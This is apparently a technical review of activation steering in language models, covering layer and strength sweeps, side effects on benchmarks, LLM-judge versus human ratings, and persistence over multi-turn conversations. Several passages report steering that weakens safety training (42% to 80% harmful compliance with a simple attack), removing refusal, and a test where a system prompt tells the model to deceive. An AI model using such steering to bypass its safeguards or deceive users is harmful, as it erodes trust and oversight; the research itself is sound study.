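A sweep measures the effect of steering directly, so it avoids the gap between tracing and steering. Raj's version first steers at every layer with coefficients of +1 and −1 to find the layer where they produce the largest difference in the probability of the target answer. It then tests the nine layers around that one at eight strengths and keeps the layer with the best combined effect in both directions.

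Raj chooses the final coefficient only after this, picking the one that has the strongest effect while keeping the loss on three general benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The upper end of the loss's 95% confidence interval must also be within the limit. Raj then tests the chosen setting on new questions without changing anything.

This procedure needs no heat maps, but it needs a lot of computing. For a 32-layer model, it tries 136 combinations of layer and coefficient on 1,233 validation questions across the seven behaviours, which takes about 168,000 forward passes. Checking eight coefficients per behaviour on the benchmarks adds nearly 250,000 questions.

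The behavioural effects were nearly as large on new questions. Across 109 chosen settings, the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions. The limits on damage were less reliable. With a limit of 1 point, only 9 of the 24 usable settings both kept their effect and stayed within the limit on new questions, compared with 40 of 55 at 3 points and 43 of 56 at 5 points. Raj notes that the 1-point limit may fail partly because the benchmark samples are too small to confirm such a small loss.

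The budget also limits only the losses it measures. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10 points on average, though only 14 of the 56 individual settings showed a clear decrease.

Sweeps on free text take far more compute. The honesty study swept 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, with five coefficients for the ordinary fixed vector and 112 test scenarios. If every combination ran on every scenario, that makes 44,800 replies for one trait and one method. The patching example had the same number of passes, but each reply of several hundred tokens needs several hundred passes, and a judge then has to score it for honesty and coherence.

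The researchers suggest concentrating on the middle layers, reusing coefficient ranges across traits and testing on fewer prompts. Testing ten layers and five coefficients on 20 scenarios would need only 1,000 replies. But the uncertainty in the best fixed-vector honesty score would grow from 2.9 points with 112 scenarios to about 7 with 20. A test with that much uncertainty could rule out a bad region of the model, but it couldn't choose between neighbouring layers.

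A gradient might narrow the search with less compute. Replacing the difference between source and target in the attribution formula with $a \cdot v$ estimates the effect of a steering vector, and one backward pass would cover every layer. Given Nanda's warning about the residual stream, the estimate would be most reliable for small coefficients, and a researcher would still have to confirm the highest-scoring layers by steering.

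### Is the middle layer good enough?

The rule that takes the least work is to steer halfway through the model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* does this, but Raj's results support it only roughly. The best layers were 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, 12 to 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 13 to 15 of 32 in Mistral 7B and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. The middle layer would be too late for Llama 2 and too early for Qwen. The error could be serious in Llama 2 because of the steep drop that Panickssery and colleagues found around layer 17.

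Within a model, the best layer varied much less across the seven behaviours. In Llama 2, it was layer 13 for five of them, 12 for sycophancy and 11 for survival instinct. One sweep per model might therefore be enough. However, all seven used the same kind of question, and Raj read the activation at the answer each time, so the similarity may partly reflect the format.

Stolfo and colleagues studied more varied instructions, and their best layers varied more too. For nine of the instructions, apparently all in Phi-3, the chosen layer ranged from 16 for replying in German to 28 for bullet lists and capital letters. Their sweep also checked perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability and so helps to detect garbled replies. When no layer improved the validation score for a format instruction, they didn't steer, an option that many sweeps lack.

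The most effective depth for steering may also have the most side effects. Raj steered each behaviour at seven depths, keeping the change the same size relative to typical activations, and measured the effect on the other six behaviours. The average side effect peaked at 0.036 about 42% of the way through the model, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths. For three of the four models, this peak lies within the range where steering worked best. A layer where steering works slightly less well could therefore be the better choice when side effects matter.

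### How much does a small error matter?

How the layer is found depends on how the method applies the vector. In the honesty study, the usual method of adding a fixed vector was fragile. Its best layer for compassion was 29, but steering beyond layer 30 at high coefficients made replies incoherent. The best coefficient was 2, and at 4 or more the average reply grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

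The choice of which tokens to steer mattered even more. With the same layer and coefficient, steering both the prompt and the reply gave an honesty score of 75, compared with 38 for steering only the reply. Reply-only steering leaves the model's activations for the deceptive system prompt unchanged. A sweep over layers alone could miss this effect.

Coefficients are also hard to compare between layers. If a vector has length 5 and the activations at that layer typically have length 50, a coefficient of 1 changes them by 10%. At a deeper layer with vectors of length 10 and activations of length 200, the same coefficient changes them by 5%. Raj therefore reports the length of the added vector as a share of the typical activation length. This makes strengths comparable, but finding the best one still requires a search.

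### Setting the strength automatically

Some methods calculate the steering strength from the activation. For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues measure how far activations extend on average along the steering direction when the prompt contains the instruction. They then shift each new activation along that direction to match the average. If the average is 8 and the current activation is at 5, they add 3; if it is at 8.5, they subtract 0.5. This replaces the search for a coefficient, but they still sweep over layers to choose one. For instructions about including or excluding a word, they also tried neighbouring strengths on held-out examples.

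The honesty study uses a classifier to decide which tokens to steer. Let $\hat v$ be the steering direction with length 1, $\rho$ the position of an activation along it, and $m$ the boundary between honest and dishonest replies. One of its methods, target projection, moves only activations below the boundary and puts them all at the same target $s$:

$$h' = h + (s-\rho)\,\hat v \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

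With a boundary of 0 and a target of 4, an activation at −1 moves by 5 and one at 2 does not move. A second method, mirror projection, moves each activation in proportion to its distance below the boundary. Both methods worked over a wider range of layers and coefficients than the fixed vector.

Both methods still require a search, because a person has to decide how far to move the activations. For honesty, both methods worked best at the highest value tried, so a higher one might have done better. The room for improvement was limited, however, because coherence was already close to the minimum the researchers allowed. The classifier can also misclassify unrelated text. In Llama, activations for ordinary benchmark prompts fell near or below the honesty boundary, so target projection steered many of them and lowered the model's general performance.

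Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, extend the idea to many layers at once. They train a classifier at each layer to separate examples of unwanted behaviour from neutral text, and use its output $g$, between 0 and 1, to scale the change. For an added vector, this gives

$$h' = h + g(h)\,a\,v$$

Someone using the method no longer has to choose one layer, but does have to choose the neutral examples, which determine what text the method leaves alone. If a layer's classifier can't detect the behaviour, $g$ is near 0.5, so the method would apply about half the full strength at that layer to all text. The researchers suggest skipping layers whose classifiers have low accuracy, which requires either a threshold or a further adjustment that they propose. This wouldn't exclude late layers like those in the honesty study, where the trait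 was easy to detect but hard to change.

Raj lists two alternatives to classifiers for narrowing the site, both from 2026. Dang and Ngo combine automatic layer selection with a rotation that preserves the activation's length. Doan and colleagues use "sparse mediation", which confines the change to the parts of the activation space thought to cause the behaviour.

### Choosing single numbers instead of a layer

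AUSteer, Feng and colleagues' method, ranks individual numbers in the activations across the whole model, so the researcher doesn't have to pick a layer. It multiplies each selected number by a factor that depends on how consistently that number distinguished the positive and negative examples. Selecting the numbers for seven tasks on Gemma 2 9B took about 15 minutes on one GPU.

The numbers in one activation can have opposite effects, which is the reason for being so selective. In one attention head of Llama 2 7B, Feng and colleagues steered every fourth number separately and measured accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Some numbers raised accuracy and others lowered it. Steering the best one gave 74.5%, compared with 70.5% without steering and 73.7% for SADI, an earlier method that steers whole heads. The advantage over SADI is small enough to be luck, since this was the best of 32 numbers,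 but the harmful numbers show why steering all of them together can waste some of the benefit.

Changing more numbers soon stopped helping. On COPA, a test of everyday reasoning, accuracy was 82.8% with fewer than 100 numbers changed, 77.2% with 200 and 70.8% with 1,000, the same as without steering.

Steering the numbers chosen by the ranking worked better than steering random ones. On Gemma 2 9B, average accuracy over five tasks was 78.2% without steering, 79.1% with random numbers and 84.0% with those chosen by the ranking. Contrastive activation addition scored 81.1%. A simpler selection rule based on the size of the differences reached 83.1%, so most of the gain didn't depend on AUSteer's way of counting.

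A person still chooses whether to steer attention heads or the feed-forward blocks, the other main component of each layer. On COPA with Llama 2, one choice scored 75.4% and the other 82.8%. The method also has two settings, the number of activations to change and the overall strength. Across tasks and models, the best number ranged from 2 to 100 and the best strength from 8 to 100.

The search for these settings can be short. With 100 validation examples per task, one search took about five minutes, and average accuracy on Llama 2 was 61.0%, compared with 61.3% after a full search. Results were stable near the best settings. On COPA, accuracy varied by only about 1.5 points over a wide range of both settings.

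### Do the settings work for a new behaviour?

Automatic selection would save the most work if settings found for some behaviours also suited new ones. The published tests mostly ask something easier.

| Method | What it chooses automatically | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| Raj's two-stage sweep | Layer and coefficient | New questions, new topics and free replies for the same behaviours |
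| Stolfo and colleagues' formula | Strength for each token | New requests with the same format instructions |
| Target and mirror projection | Which tokens to steer, and how far | Other honesty tests, with the same vector |
| Dynamically scaled steering | Strength at each layer and token | Mainly toxic text |
| AUSteer | Which numbers to change | Tasks for which it had already selected numbers and settings |

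Steering vectors can lose much of their effect on new topics. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about one subject, either politics or language technology, and tested them on the other without changing the layer or coefficient. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases, and in 9 of them it was clearly different from zero. In the 9 cases where steering had clearly worked on the original subject, it typically kept a little under half of its effect when tested on the other.

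The honesty settings transferred better to another benchmark. On MASK, a separate test of honesty, target projection raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.6% to 81.2%. This suggests that one careful search can find settings that work for several uses of the same vector, including the multi-turn conversations in which the researchers later used similar settings.

AUSteer's results are less encouraging for new behaviours, because different tasks shared very few of the selected numbers. A layer chosen by a sweep has a better chance of working for a new behaviour, since the best layers for Raj's seven behaviours were close together in each model. Researchers could test this with data like Raj's by choosing the layer from six behaviours, applying it to the seventh, and comparing the result with that of a full search. The seventh behaviour should come in a different format, such as free replies,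 because otherwise the test might only show that one layer suits multiple-choice questions.

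## What do short tests and few human ratings fail to show?

Short tests show whether steering changes a model's choice between given answers, or the wording of a brief reply. They often miss damage to other behaviours and abilities, and they can't show whether people would want the steered text. LLM judges can easily score thousands of open-ended replies. In the one direct comparison below, the judge ranked steering methods in the same order as human raters did, but often disagreed with them about individual replies.

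### Choosing an answer, writing a reply and counting words

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a vector makes a model more polite. She could show the model a question with a polite answer and a rude one, and measure how much steering raises the probability of the polite answer. This takes one forward pass and gives an exact number, but it only measures the probability of sentences that somebody else wrote.

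A researcher could instead let the model write its own reply to a short prompt, which is closer to what a user would see. Somebody then has to judge the reply, and if the model picks each token at random according to its probability, a second reply might be quite different. The researcher could also count polite phrases such as "please" and "thank you". Counting is quick and easy to repeat, but a rude reply such as "Would you please stop wasting my time? Thank you" contains both phrases.

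A steering vector can change a model's multiple-choice answers without changing its free replies in the same way. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) used contrastive activation addition to steer Llama 2 7B Chat towards accepting correction. They also gave the model a system prompt with the instruction never to let users change it, then asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. When the question listed a "yes" and a "no" answer, the steered model chose "yes". When they removed only those two options, it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization".

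This example has only one randomly sampled reply in each format, so it doesn't show how often the vector fails. Raj's later results for refusal and hallucination, described in the previous section, are better evidence that the problem is common.

Steering can also have an effect that a single reply doesn't show. Pres and colleagues steered the same model towards short-term rewards and had it complete a sentence about taking a new car now or a better one in a year. It wrote that it would prefer the "latter option". But the words "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%, and "shorter" and "short" had another 16% between them, so more than half of samples would have begun with a word for the short-term option. Without steering, none of the ten most likely words favoured that option.

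Word counts work best when the steering target has its own vocabulary. Turner and colleagues could measure the effect of their wedding vector by counting words such as "bride" and "honeymoon", but Pres and colleagues point out that abstract behaviours have no such word list.

Sentiment is a favourable case. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers, and scored their sentiment with a word list and a trained classifier. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two scores were similar and rose steadily with steering strength.

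Neither score measures whether a summary is true. Strong steering first made the models invent facts that suited the requested sentiment, and then made them repeat words associated with it. A summary that turned a company's loss into a profit would score well for positivity. The researchers also compared the summaries with reference texts, partly by counting shared words, but changing "fell" to "rose" would barely affect that count. Judged by sentiment scores alone, steering would look far better than prompting. On the smallest Llama model, a steering strength of 2 raised average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.27 for a prompt that asked for optimism.

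### Four requirements for a better test

Pres and colleagues argue that a test of steering should use open-ended text like that in the intended application, take account of the probabilities the model assigns to the words it produces, give scores that are comparable between behaviours, and include the unsteered model as a baseline.

The researchers' own test used 50 open-ended prompts per dataset. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that opposed it. The researchers measured the log-likelihood of each continuation (the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it) with and without steering, then put the results on a common scale. A good vector should make the matching continuations more likely and the opposing ones less likely. They reported the hardest cases separately, which were the quarter of matching continuations that were least likely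 without steering and the quarter of opposing ones that were most likely.

| Method and target | Matching texts | Opposing texts | Increase in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, truthfulness | +0.08 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| Contrastive activation addition, less hallucination | +0.03 | −0.04 | 0.07 |
| Contrastive activation addition, accepting correction | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
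| Contrastive activation addition, short-term reward | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Inference-time intervention, which changes the activations of selected attention heads, clearly separated the true continuations from the false ones. The vector for short-term reward mostly made all the texts less likely, whichever option they favoured.

Pres and colleagues conclude that some interventions work less well than earlier studies had reported. The drop can't be expressed as a percentage because the earlier studies used a different measure, the probability of an answer letter. Even so, the results for accepting correction differ greatly. In Panickssery and colleagues' test on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the vector clearly raised the probability of the answer that accepted correction. In the new test, on the 7-billion-parameter model, texts that accepted correction became no more likely.

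The new test has weaknesses too. A quarter of 50 prompts is 12 or 13, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could be noise. Llama 2 was also scored on texts written by GPT-4, whose style may be unusual for Llama 2. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that their test therefore only partly meets their first requirement.

### Which recommendations did later researchers follow?

At about the same time, a group of researchers who had tested steering vectors criticised the field's reliance on artificial tests. They recommended testing with open-ended questions, multi-turn conversations and tasks in which the model acts as an agent. They also wanted shared benchmarks, published examples of failure, and routine reports of the damage steering does to a model's general abilities.

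Researchers have taken up several of these ideas. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses an LLM judge to score free replies, on the grounds that they reflect real behaviour better than multiple-choice answers. It also measures how often steered models comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. However, its main experiments cover only the three behaviours that are easiest to steer, because many others hardly respond to steering. This choice is sensible for a study of side effects, but the results can't represent steering in general.

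AxBench gave researchers a shared benchmark, and Raj's study added general ability as a criterion for choosing the steering strength. Tests of long conversations followed in 2026. None of the studies in this section steers a model that uses tools or works through a long task, where one wrong step can spoil later steps.

### How much ability does steering cost?

Raj limits how much ability a model may lose through steering, as measured on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday events). The search for steering settings covered 56 combinations of four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions. When the permitted loss was 1 percentage point, the search found no useful setting for 32 of these combinations and left the model unsteered.

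Steering still had a clear effect on new questions in 23 of the other 24 cases. All 23 would therefore have passed a test of behaviour alone, including 14 whose side effects were, or might have been, too large. With a limit of 3 points, 48 settings would have passed, including 8 of this kind.

The short behavioural test did detect a real effect, since random directions of the same length as the steering vectors hardly changed the behaviour. Raj also scaled random directions to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did, and these had almost no effect on the behaviour either.

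The benchmark closest to its limit was mostly MMLU in Llama 3.1 8B and often HellaSwag in the other three models, so a researcher who checked only one of these benchmarks could miss the largest loss. None of the limits covered perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rose by an average of 6.6% and rose more with stronger steering.

The 10-point fall on the maths test GSM8K needs more careful interpretation, because Raj used only 64 questions and 10 points is just six or seven of them. If a steered model failed 12 questions that it had solved without steering, and solved 5 that it had failed, the net loss would be 7 questions, or 11 points. But the 95% confidence interval would run from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 23. With so few questions, the lack of a clear decrease doesn't show that a setting is harmless.

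Removing failed replies can also hide damage. All the sets that Raj excluded because of an unfinished reply came from two conditions. On Llama 3.1 8B, 7 of 24 replies steered away from refusal and 5 of 24 steered towards hallucination didn't end. Raj reports these counts, but the average behaviour scores don't reflect them. A user would notice an endless reply before noticing a small change in the model's willingness to refuse.

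### Changes in behaviour that nobody was trying to steer

Steering can make a model more flattering or more biased while leaving its knowledge of science intact. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods on 18 datasets in nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour and reasoning. It steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured the other areas as well as the targeted one.

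For the intended behaviour, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the vector achieved. If $y$ is the score without steering and $y'$ the score with it, both between 0 and 1, then for one dataset

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{y' - y}{1 - y}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 0.5. For side effects, which they call entanglement, they took the root mean square of the changes on the $m$ datasets from other areas:

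$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{d=1}^{m}(y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

Squaring stops gains from cancelling losses and gives large changes more weight. If one of nine datasets falls by 30 points and the other eight don't change, the plain average is a fall of 3.3 points, while the entanglement is 10 points.

A researcher who tested only reasoning would have missed steering's effects on social behaviour and political views. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case, but social behaviours such as flattery and encouraging users to stay in the conversation got worse by up to 76%. Steering against hallucination moved political views by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model.

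The largest side effects shouldn't be taken as typical of helpful steering. In the refusal experiments, the researchers broke the model's safety training by removing its tendency to refuse harmful requests. They also rejected settings that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering was often more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

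Conditional steering, which applies the change only to prompts that resemble the target cases, reduced the side effects but did not remove them. On Llama 3.1 8B, conditional steering against one kind of hallucination still made the model more biased and less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Differences in test format may partly explain why Siu and colleagues found stable reasoning scores while Raj found a fall in maths accuracy. Siu and colleagues' main reasoning tests used multiple-choice questions, whereas GSM8K requires a model to write out a solution, and an early mistake can make the final answer wrong. The studies also used different steering strengths, which may also contribute to the difference in results.

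*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examined six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and found that steering for an apparently unrelated trait could weaken the models' safety training. In one example, steering towards self-awareness led a model to comply with 42% of harmful requests, and adding a simple attack to the prompt raised this to 80%.

Braun and colleagues' study steered summaries for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, and found few side effects among these four properties. Steering for toxicity also made summaries more negative, but steering for sentiment didn't make them more toxic. The study measured only these properties, so it wouldn't have detected a change in flattery or political views.

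### What does an LLM judge see?

A judge's score can be influenced by what the judge receives besides the reply and a rubric that defines each score. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), the judge's prompt names the intended steering direction and includes the original and steered replies with labels. The judge then rates how strongly the steered reply corresponds to that direction, from 1 to 100. Seeing both replies helps the judge notice a change, but the judge also knows from the labels which reply should show the behaviour. Unlabelled replies in random order would allow the same comparison with less risk of bias.

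Raj hid the model's name and the steering condition from the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had it score each reply separately. This prevents the judge from favouring replies labelled as steered, but doesn't show that it classifies flattery or refusal as people would. Raj acknowledges that nobody compared its scores with human ratings.

The rubric can also blend separate qualities. AxBench avoids this by scoring concept, relevance and fluency in three separate calls, so a high score for mentioning fishing can't directly raise the fluency score. Xenos and colleagues asked for three scores in one call when they tested emotion and personality. They told the judge not to mix the scores and gave it examples of poor, middling and good fluency. These instructions may help, but only separate calls ensure that one score can't influence the next.

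A judge may also overlook the same problems as the researchers. If the rubric covers only politeness, the judge isn't instructed to report that a polite reply is also evasive. Running the judge again with the same rubric would repeat the omission.

### When 23 people rated the same replies

Xenos and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human ratings on 296 replies. They used ten concepts from AxBench, six instructions for each concept and five conditions (four steering methods and the unsteered model). This gave 300 replies, but the judge failed to return a score for four of them.

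Twenty-three raters each scored 17 or 18 replies, which took about half an hour. They didn't know which method had produced a reply, and nobody saw two replies to the same instruction. They first rated fluency from the reply alone, then saw the instruction and rated relevance, and finally saw the concept and rated how present it was in the reply. Each scale ran from 0 to 2. Two replies had obvious correct ratings, and the researchers excluded anyone who got either wrong.

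People and the judge ranked the five conditions in the same order, and both gave the researchers' own method a combined score of 1.01. Two unrelated rankings of five conditions would match only once in 120 times. But parts of the order were easy to get right, because one condition was an unsteered model that rarely mentioned the concept and the winning method was well ahead of the rest. The result is weaker evidence that a judge can separate two methods of similar quality.

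Agreement on single replies was much lower. The rank correlation between people's scores and the judge's was 0.55 for the presence of the concept, 0.55 for relevance and only 0.19 for fluency. People gave 77% of replies the top fluency score, while the judge gave 59% of replies the middle score. On average, people scored fluency 0.33 points higher than the judge did.

Xenos and colleagues attribute this to the judge's stricter standard, not to a disagreement about which replies are better. They add that when most human scores are at the top of the scale, they vary too little to correlate strongly with the judge's scores. This is a fair explanation of the low figure, but it also means that the study can't confirm the judge's finer distinctions in fluency. A minimum score set with one judge also can't be applied unchanged to human ratings. If a later study required a fluency score of 2, about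 three-quarters of these replies would pass with human raters and at most 41% with the judge.

A constant difference between the judge's scores and people's, such as scoring every reply 0.33 too low, doesn't affect comparisons between methods. But if the judge scores steered replies 0.5 too low and unsteered ones 0.1 too low, the measured gap between them is off by 0.4. Researchers can check for this by comparing the judge's scores with people's separately for each method.

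The human ratings were uncertain as well. Of the 296 replies, 202 had only one rater, and the average was 1.39 ratings per reply. Where several people rated the same reply, they agreed exactly 71% of the time on fluency, 67% on relevance and 55% on the concept. Some of the judge's apparent error therefore comes from disagreement between people, and averaging several ratings per reply would probably raise the correlations.

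The raters also scored the winning method lower than the unsteered replies for fluency on a third of the instructions and for relevance on 41%. The combined score doesn't show these drops because the method's large lead on the concept more than offset them. Someone who cared mainly about relevance might prefer the unsteered model.

### How many ratings are enough?

The number of ratings depends on how much scores vary and how small a difference matters. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the scores in each group, $D$ the difference the researcher wants to detect, and $n$ the number of replies per group, with one rating each. The difference between the two group averages has a standard error of

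$$s\sqrt{2/n}$$

For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, $D$ must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance test and 0.84 for the 80% chance). Solving $D = 2.8\,s\sqrt{2/n}$ for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{D^2}$$

If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, detecting a 0.4-point difference in average rating between a steered and an unsteered model takes 16 × 1.44 / 0.16 = 144 ratings of each model, or 288 in total. Detecting a 0.2-point difference takes four times as many.

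| Difference to detect | Ratings per group |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 144 |
| 0.2 | 576 |
| 0.1 | 2,304 |

The formula assumes independent ratings. If 12 people each rate the same 12 replies, the 144 ratings are not independent because they cover only 12 replies, and one odd reply can affect the whole result. Raters also differ in leniency, so each rater should see a similar number of replies from every group.

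Using the same prompts in both groups reduces the number of prompts needed. If the scores for the two replies to a prompt correlate at $\rho$, the researcher needs about $16(1-\rho)s^2/D^2$ prompts. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.4 takes 72 prompts instead of 144.

These figures suggest caution about some of Raj's free-reply results. Each behaviour had at most 96 replies per condition, scored on a five-point scale. If the standard deviation was 1.2 and the correlation 0.5, the study could reliably detect differences of about 0.35 or more. The 0.48 rise in sycophancy is large enough, but the 0.22 rise in hallucination and the 0.11 fall in refusal under positive steering are too small. The vector may therefore have had no effect on refusal, rather than the opposite of the intended effect. The same calculation applies even though an LLM judge scored the replies, because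 using a judge doesn't remove the variation between prompts.

Xenos and colleagues had about 59 replies per method. With a standard deviation of 0.8 on their three-point scale, and ignoring the precision gained by using the same instructions for every method, that would be enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.4 points. Methods that differed by less could have been ranked in the wrong order.

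### What can judges replace, and what can only users report?

Judges are most useful for searching through settings. In the human study, people took about 1.7 minutes to rate each reply. At that rate, the 44,800 replies in the honesty sweep described in the previous section would have taken nearly 1,300 hours to rate, for one trait and one method. A judge can discard settings that produce garbled text or have no visible effect, and people can then rate replies from the few that remain.

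Human ratings are practical for a final comparison. Reading 144 replies from each of five methods, or 720 in total, would take about 20 hours. If people rate a random sample from each method, researchers can estimate the judge's average error for that method and correct its scores on the rest. A sample of 10 replies would be too small, because the uncertainty in the correction would be as large as the difference researchers were trying to detect.

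Paid raters can only answer the questions researchers ask. Xenos and colleagues told theirs to ignore whether a reply was correct, complete or useful when rating its relevance, and to ignore whether the concept belonged in the reply when rating the concept. These instructions suit a test of whether steering can insert a concept, but they also mean that a reply to a request for legal advice could get full marks for mentioning fishing, although the person who asked would probably find this absurd.

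A rater can say that a reply sounds sympathetic, but only the person who wrote about a bereavement can say whether it comforted them or felt formulaic. Users can also report whether they acted on the advice, whether it turned out to be right, and whether they would come back. Some problems appear only with continued use, such as irritation at a phrase that seemed kind the first time, or repetition that builds up over many turns. But users may enjoy flattery that leads them to a bad decision, so a study of real use would need to record what happened to them as well as their satisfaction.

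## Does steered behaviour last through a long conversation?

Steered behaviour can last for 5 to 20 turns if the vector stays on, but the text often gets worse. In two studies from 2026, an ordinary fixed vector still produced the intended behaviour late in the conversation, but the replies became more repetitive or less fluent. Cleaner vectors and more selective ways of adding them reduced these problems. None of the long-conversation experiments below tests whether the behaviour continues after someone switches the vector off.

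### Sustained effect and carry-over

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards politeness and its tenth reply is polite. She has measured a sustained effect if she added the vector on all ten turns, or carry-over if she stopped adding it after the fifth.

Someone who wants a polite assistant needs only the sustained effect, because leaving the vector on slows generation very little. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Llama 3.3 70B took 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering and 60.6 to 61.3 with it. Carry-over matters when steering has to stop partway through, for example when a user chatting with a playful persona asks about chest pain. It also matters in experiments that switch steering on and off within one conversation, because earlier steering may still influence replies that are meant to be unsteered.

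Steering early in a conversation can affect later turns through the text or through the KV cache. The text has an effect because the model's earlier replies stay in its context, and a conversation full of polite replies makes another polite reply more likely, whoever wrote them.

The cache route involves the key and value that every attention layer computes for each token. The key determines how much attention later tokens give that token, and the value is the information they take from it. The model caches both so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Adding a vector at one layer changes the residual stream from there upwards, so it also changes the keys and values in the layers above. These altered entries stay in the cache after steering stops, which is known as cache contamination.

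A rough calculation shows what contamination does in the first layer above the injection site. Let $W_V$ be the matrix that turns an activation into a value, and let $S$ be the share of its attention that the current token gives to earlier steered tokens. If we ignore normalisation, the attention output changes by

$$S\,a\,W_V v$$

even if nobody is steering the current token. If the transformed vector $a\,W_V v$ has length 2 and steered tokens receive 60% of the attention, the current token gets a push of length 1.2.

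The altered keys change the share of attention that goes to steered tokens. If we also ignore the effect of token positions, steering adds the same amount to the attention score of every steered token. An extra 0.5 multiplies the odds of attending to those tokens by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, which raises their share from 60% to 71%. If the researcher steers every token in the context, these additions cancel because attention depends only on the differences between scores, but the altered values still have their effect.

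### Evidence that the cache route matters

Turner and colleagues' early method added the steering vector only near the start of the prompt, so it could affect later tokens only through the altered keys and values, and then through the words the model had begun to write. Their wedding vector worked well, but the continuations were short, so they don't show how long the effect lasts.

The honesty study offers a cleaner comparison. Steering only the reply restored much less honesty than steering both the prompt and the reply. The same was true of compassion, and of both traits in a second model. The scores below are for the ordinary fixed vector under a malicious system prompt. Both steered conditions used the same layer and coefficient.

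| Model and trait (0 to 100) | No steering | Reply only | Prompt and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, honesty | 24 | 38 | 75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, compassion | 25 | 62 | 78 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, honesty | 31 | 45 | 80 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, compassion | 20 | 60 | 71 |

The two steered conditions used the same prompt text and applied the same vector to the reply. They differed only in the prompt's activations, which affect the reply through the cached keys and values. On Llama, steering raised honesty by 51 points, and 37 of those came from changing the prompt's activations.

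This is strong evidence that altered cache entries can affect later text, but their effect is probably smaller in an ordinary conversation. The prompt contained an instruction to deceive, and much of the gain may have come from weakening that instruction. The vector also stayed on during the reply, so the comparison doesn't measure carry-over. Steering only the prompt would have measured it for a single turn.

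### A test that separates the two routes

A researcher can separate the routes over several turns by steering a model for five turns, stopping, and then continuing the conversation in two copies. In one copy she keeps the cache. In the other she deletes it and has the unsteered model process the same text again, which produces clean keys and values. Both copies continue from the same text, so any difference between the later replies comes from the cache.

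She can complete the comparison with a conversation that nobody steered. If the model processes its unsteered text while she adds the vector, and she then removes the vector, the cache is altered but the words are not. Suppose the next replies receive these politeness scores:

| Earlier replies | Cache | Politeness of later replies |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Clean | 40 |
| Steered | Recomputed without steering | 55 |
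| Unsteered | Computed with steering | 46 |
| Steered | Kept from the steered turns | 64 |

In this invented example, the text adds 15 points and the cache adds 6. Together they add 24 rather than 21, so each slightly strengthens the other. If the score would have been 80 with the vector still on, steering had added 40 points, and carry-over preserves 24 of them.

The researcher should use the same user messages in all four conditions and continue the conversation for several turns after steering stops. Each new reply adds text and cache entries produced without steering, so the effect of the earlier steering may fade. If the first five replies are steered, they make up all the earlier replies at turn 6 but only a third of them at turn 16.

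Some newer models, such as the Qwen3.5 models used in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026), alternate between ordinary attention and linear attention. A linear-attention layer keeps a running summary of earlier tokens instead of a separate key and value for each one, so the researcher would have to recompute that summary as well.

This distinction also matters in practice, because a chat service may delete the cache when a user leaves and reprocess the saved text when they return. If part of the steered behaviour depended on the cache, the model would then behave differently, even though the text of the conversation was the same.

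### Honesty and compassion over 5 and 10 turns

The honesty study tested whether steering effects lasted, using 20 honesty conversations of 5 turns and 40 compassion conversations of 10 turns. In the honesty test, the steered model played an agent responsible for a failure with several parts, such as publishing a working access key for a company's servers. The system prompt told it to admit as little as possible. In each turn, a simulated user followed a script to ask about one hidden part of the failure, and pressed harder if the model left something out.

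In the compassion test, an unsteered copy of the model played an emotionally overwhelmed person looking for support. The researchers used the system prompt to instruct the steered copy to be dismissive. They reused the layers and coefficients from their single-turn tests and steered all tokens, including those in the prompt.

They compared the fixed vector with target projection and mirror projection, the two selective methods described earlier, which move only activations on the wrong side of a boundary. The formula for mirror projection is

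$$h' = h + 2a(m-\rho)\,\hat v \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

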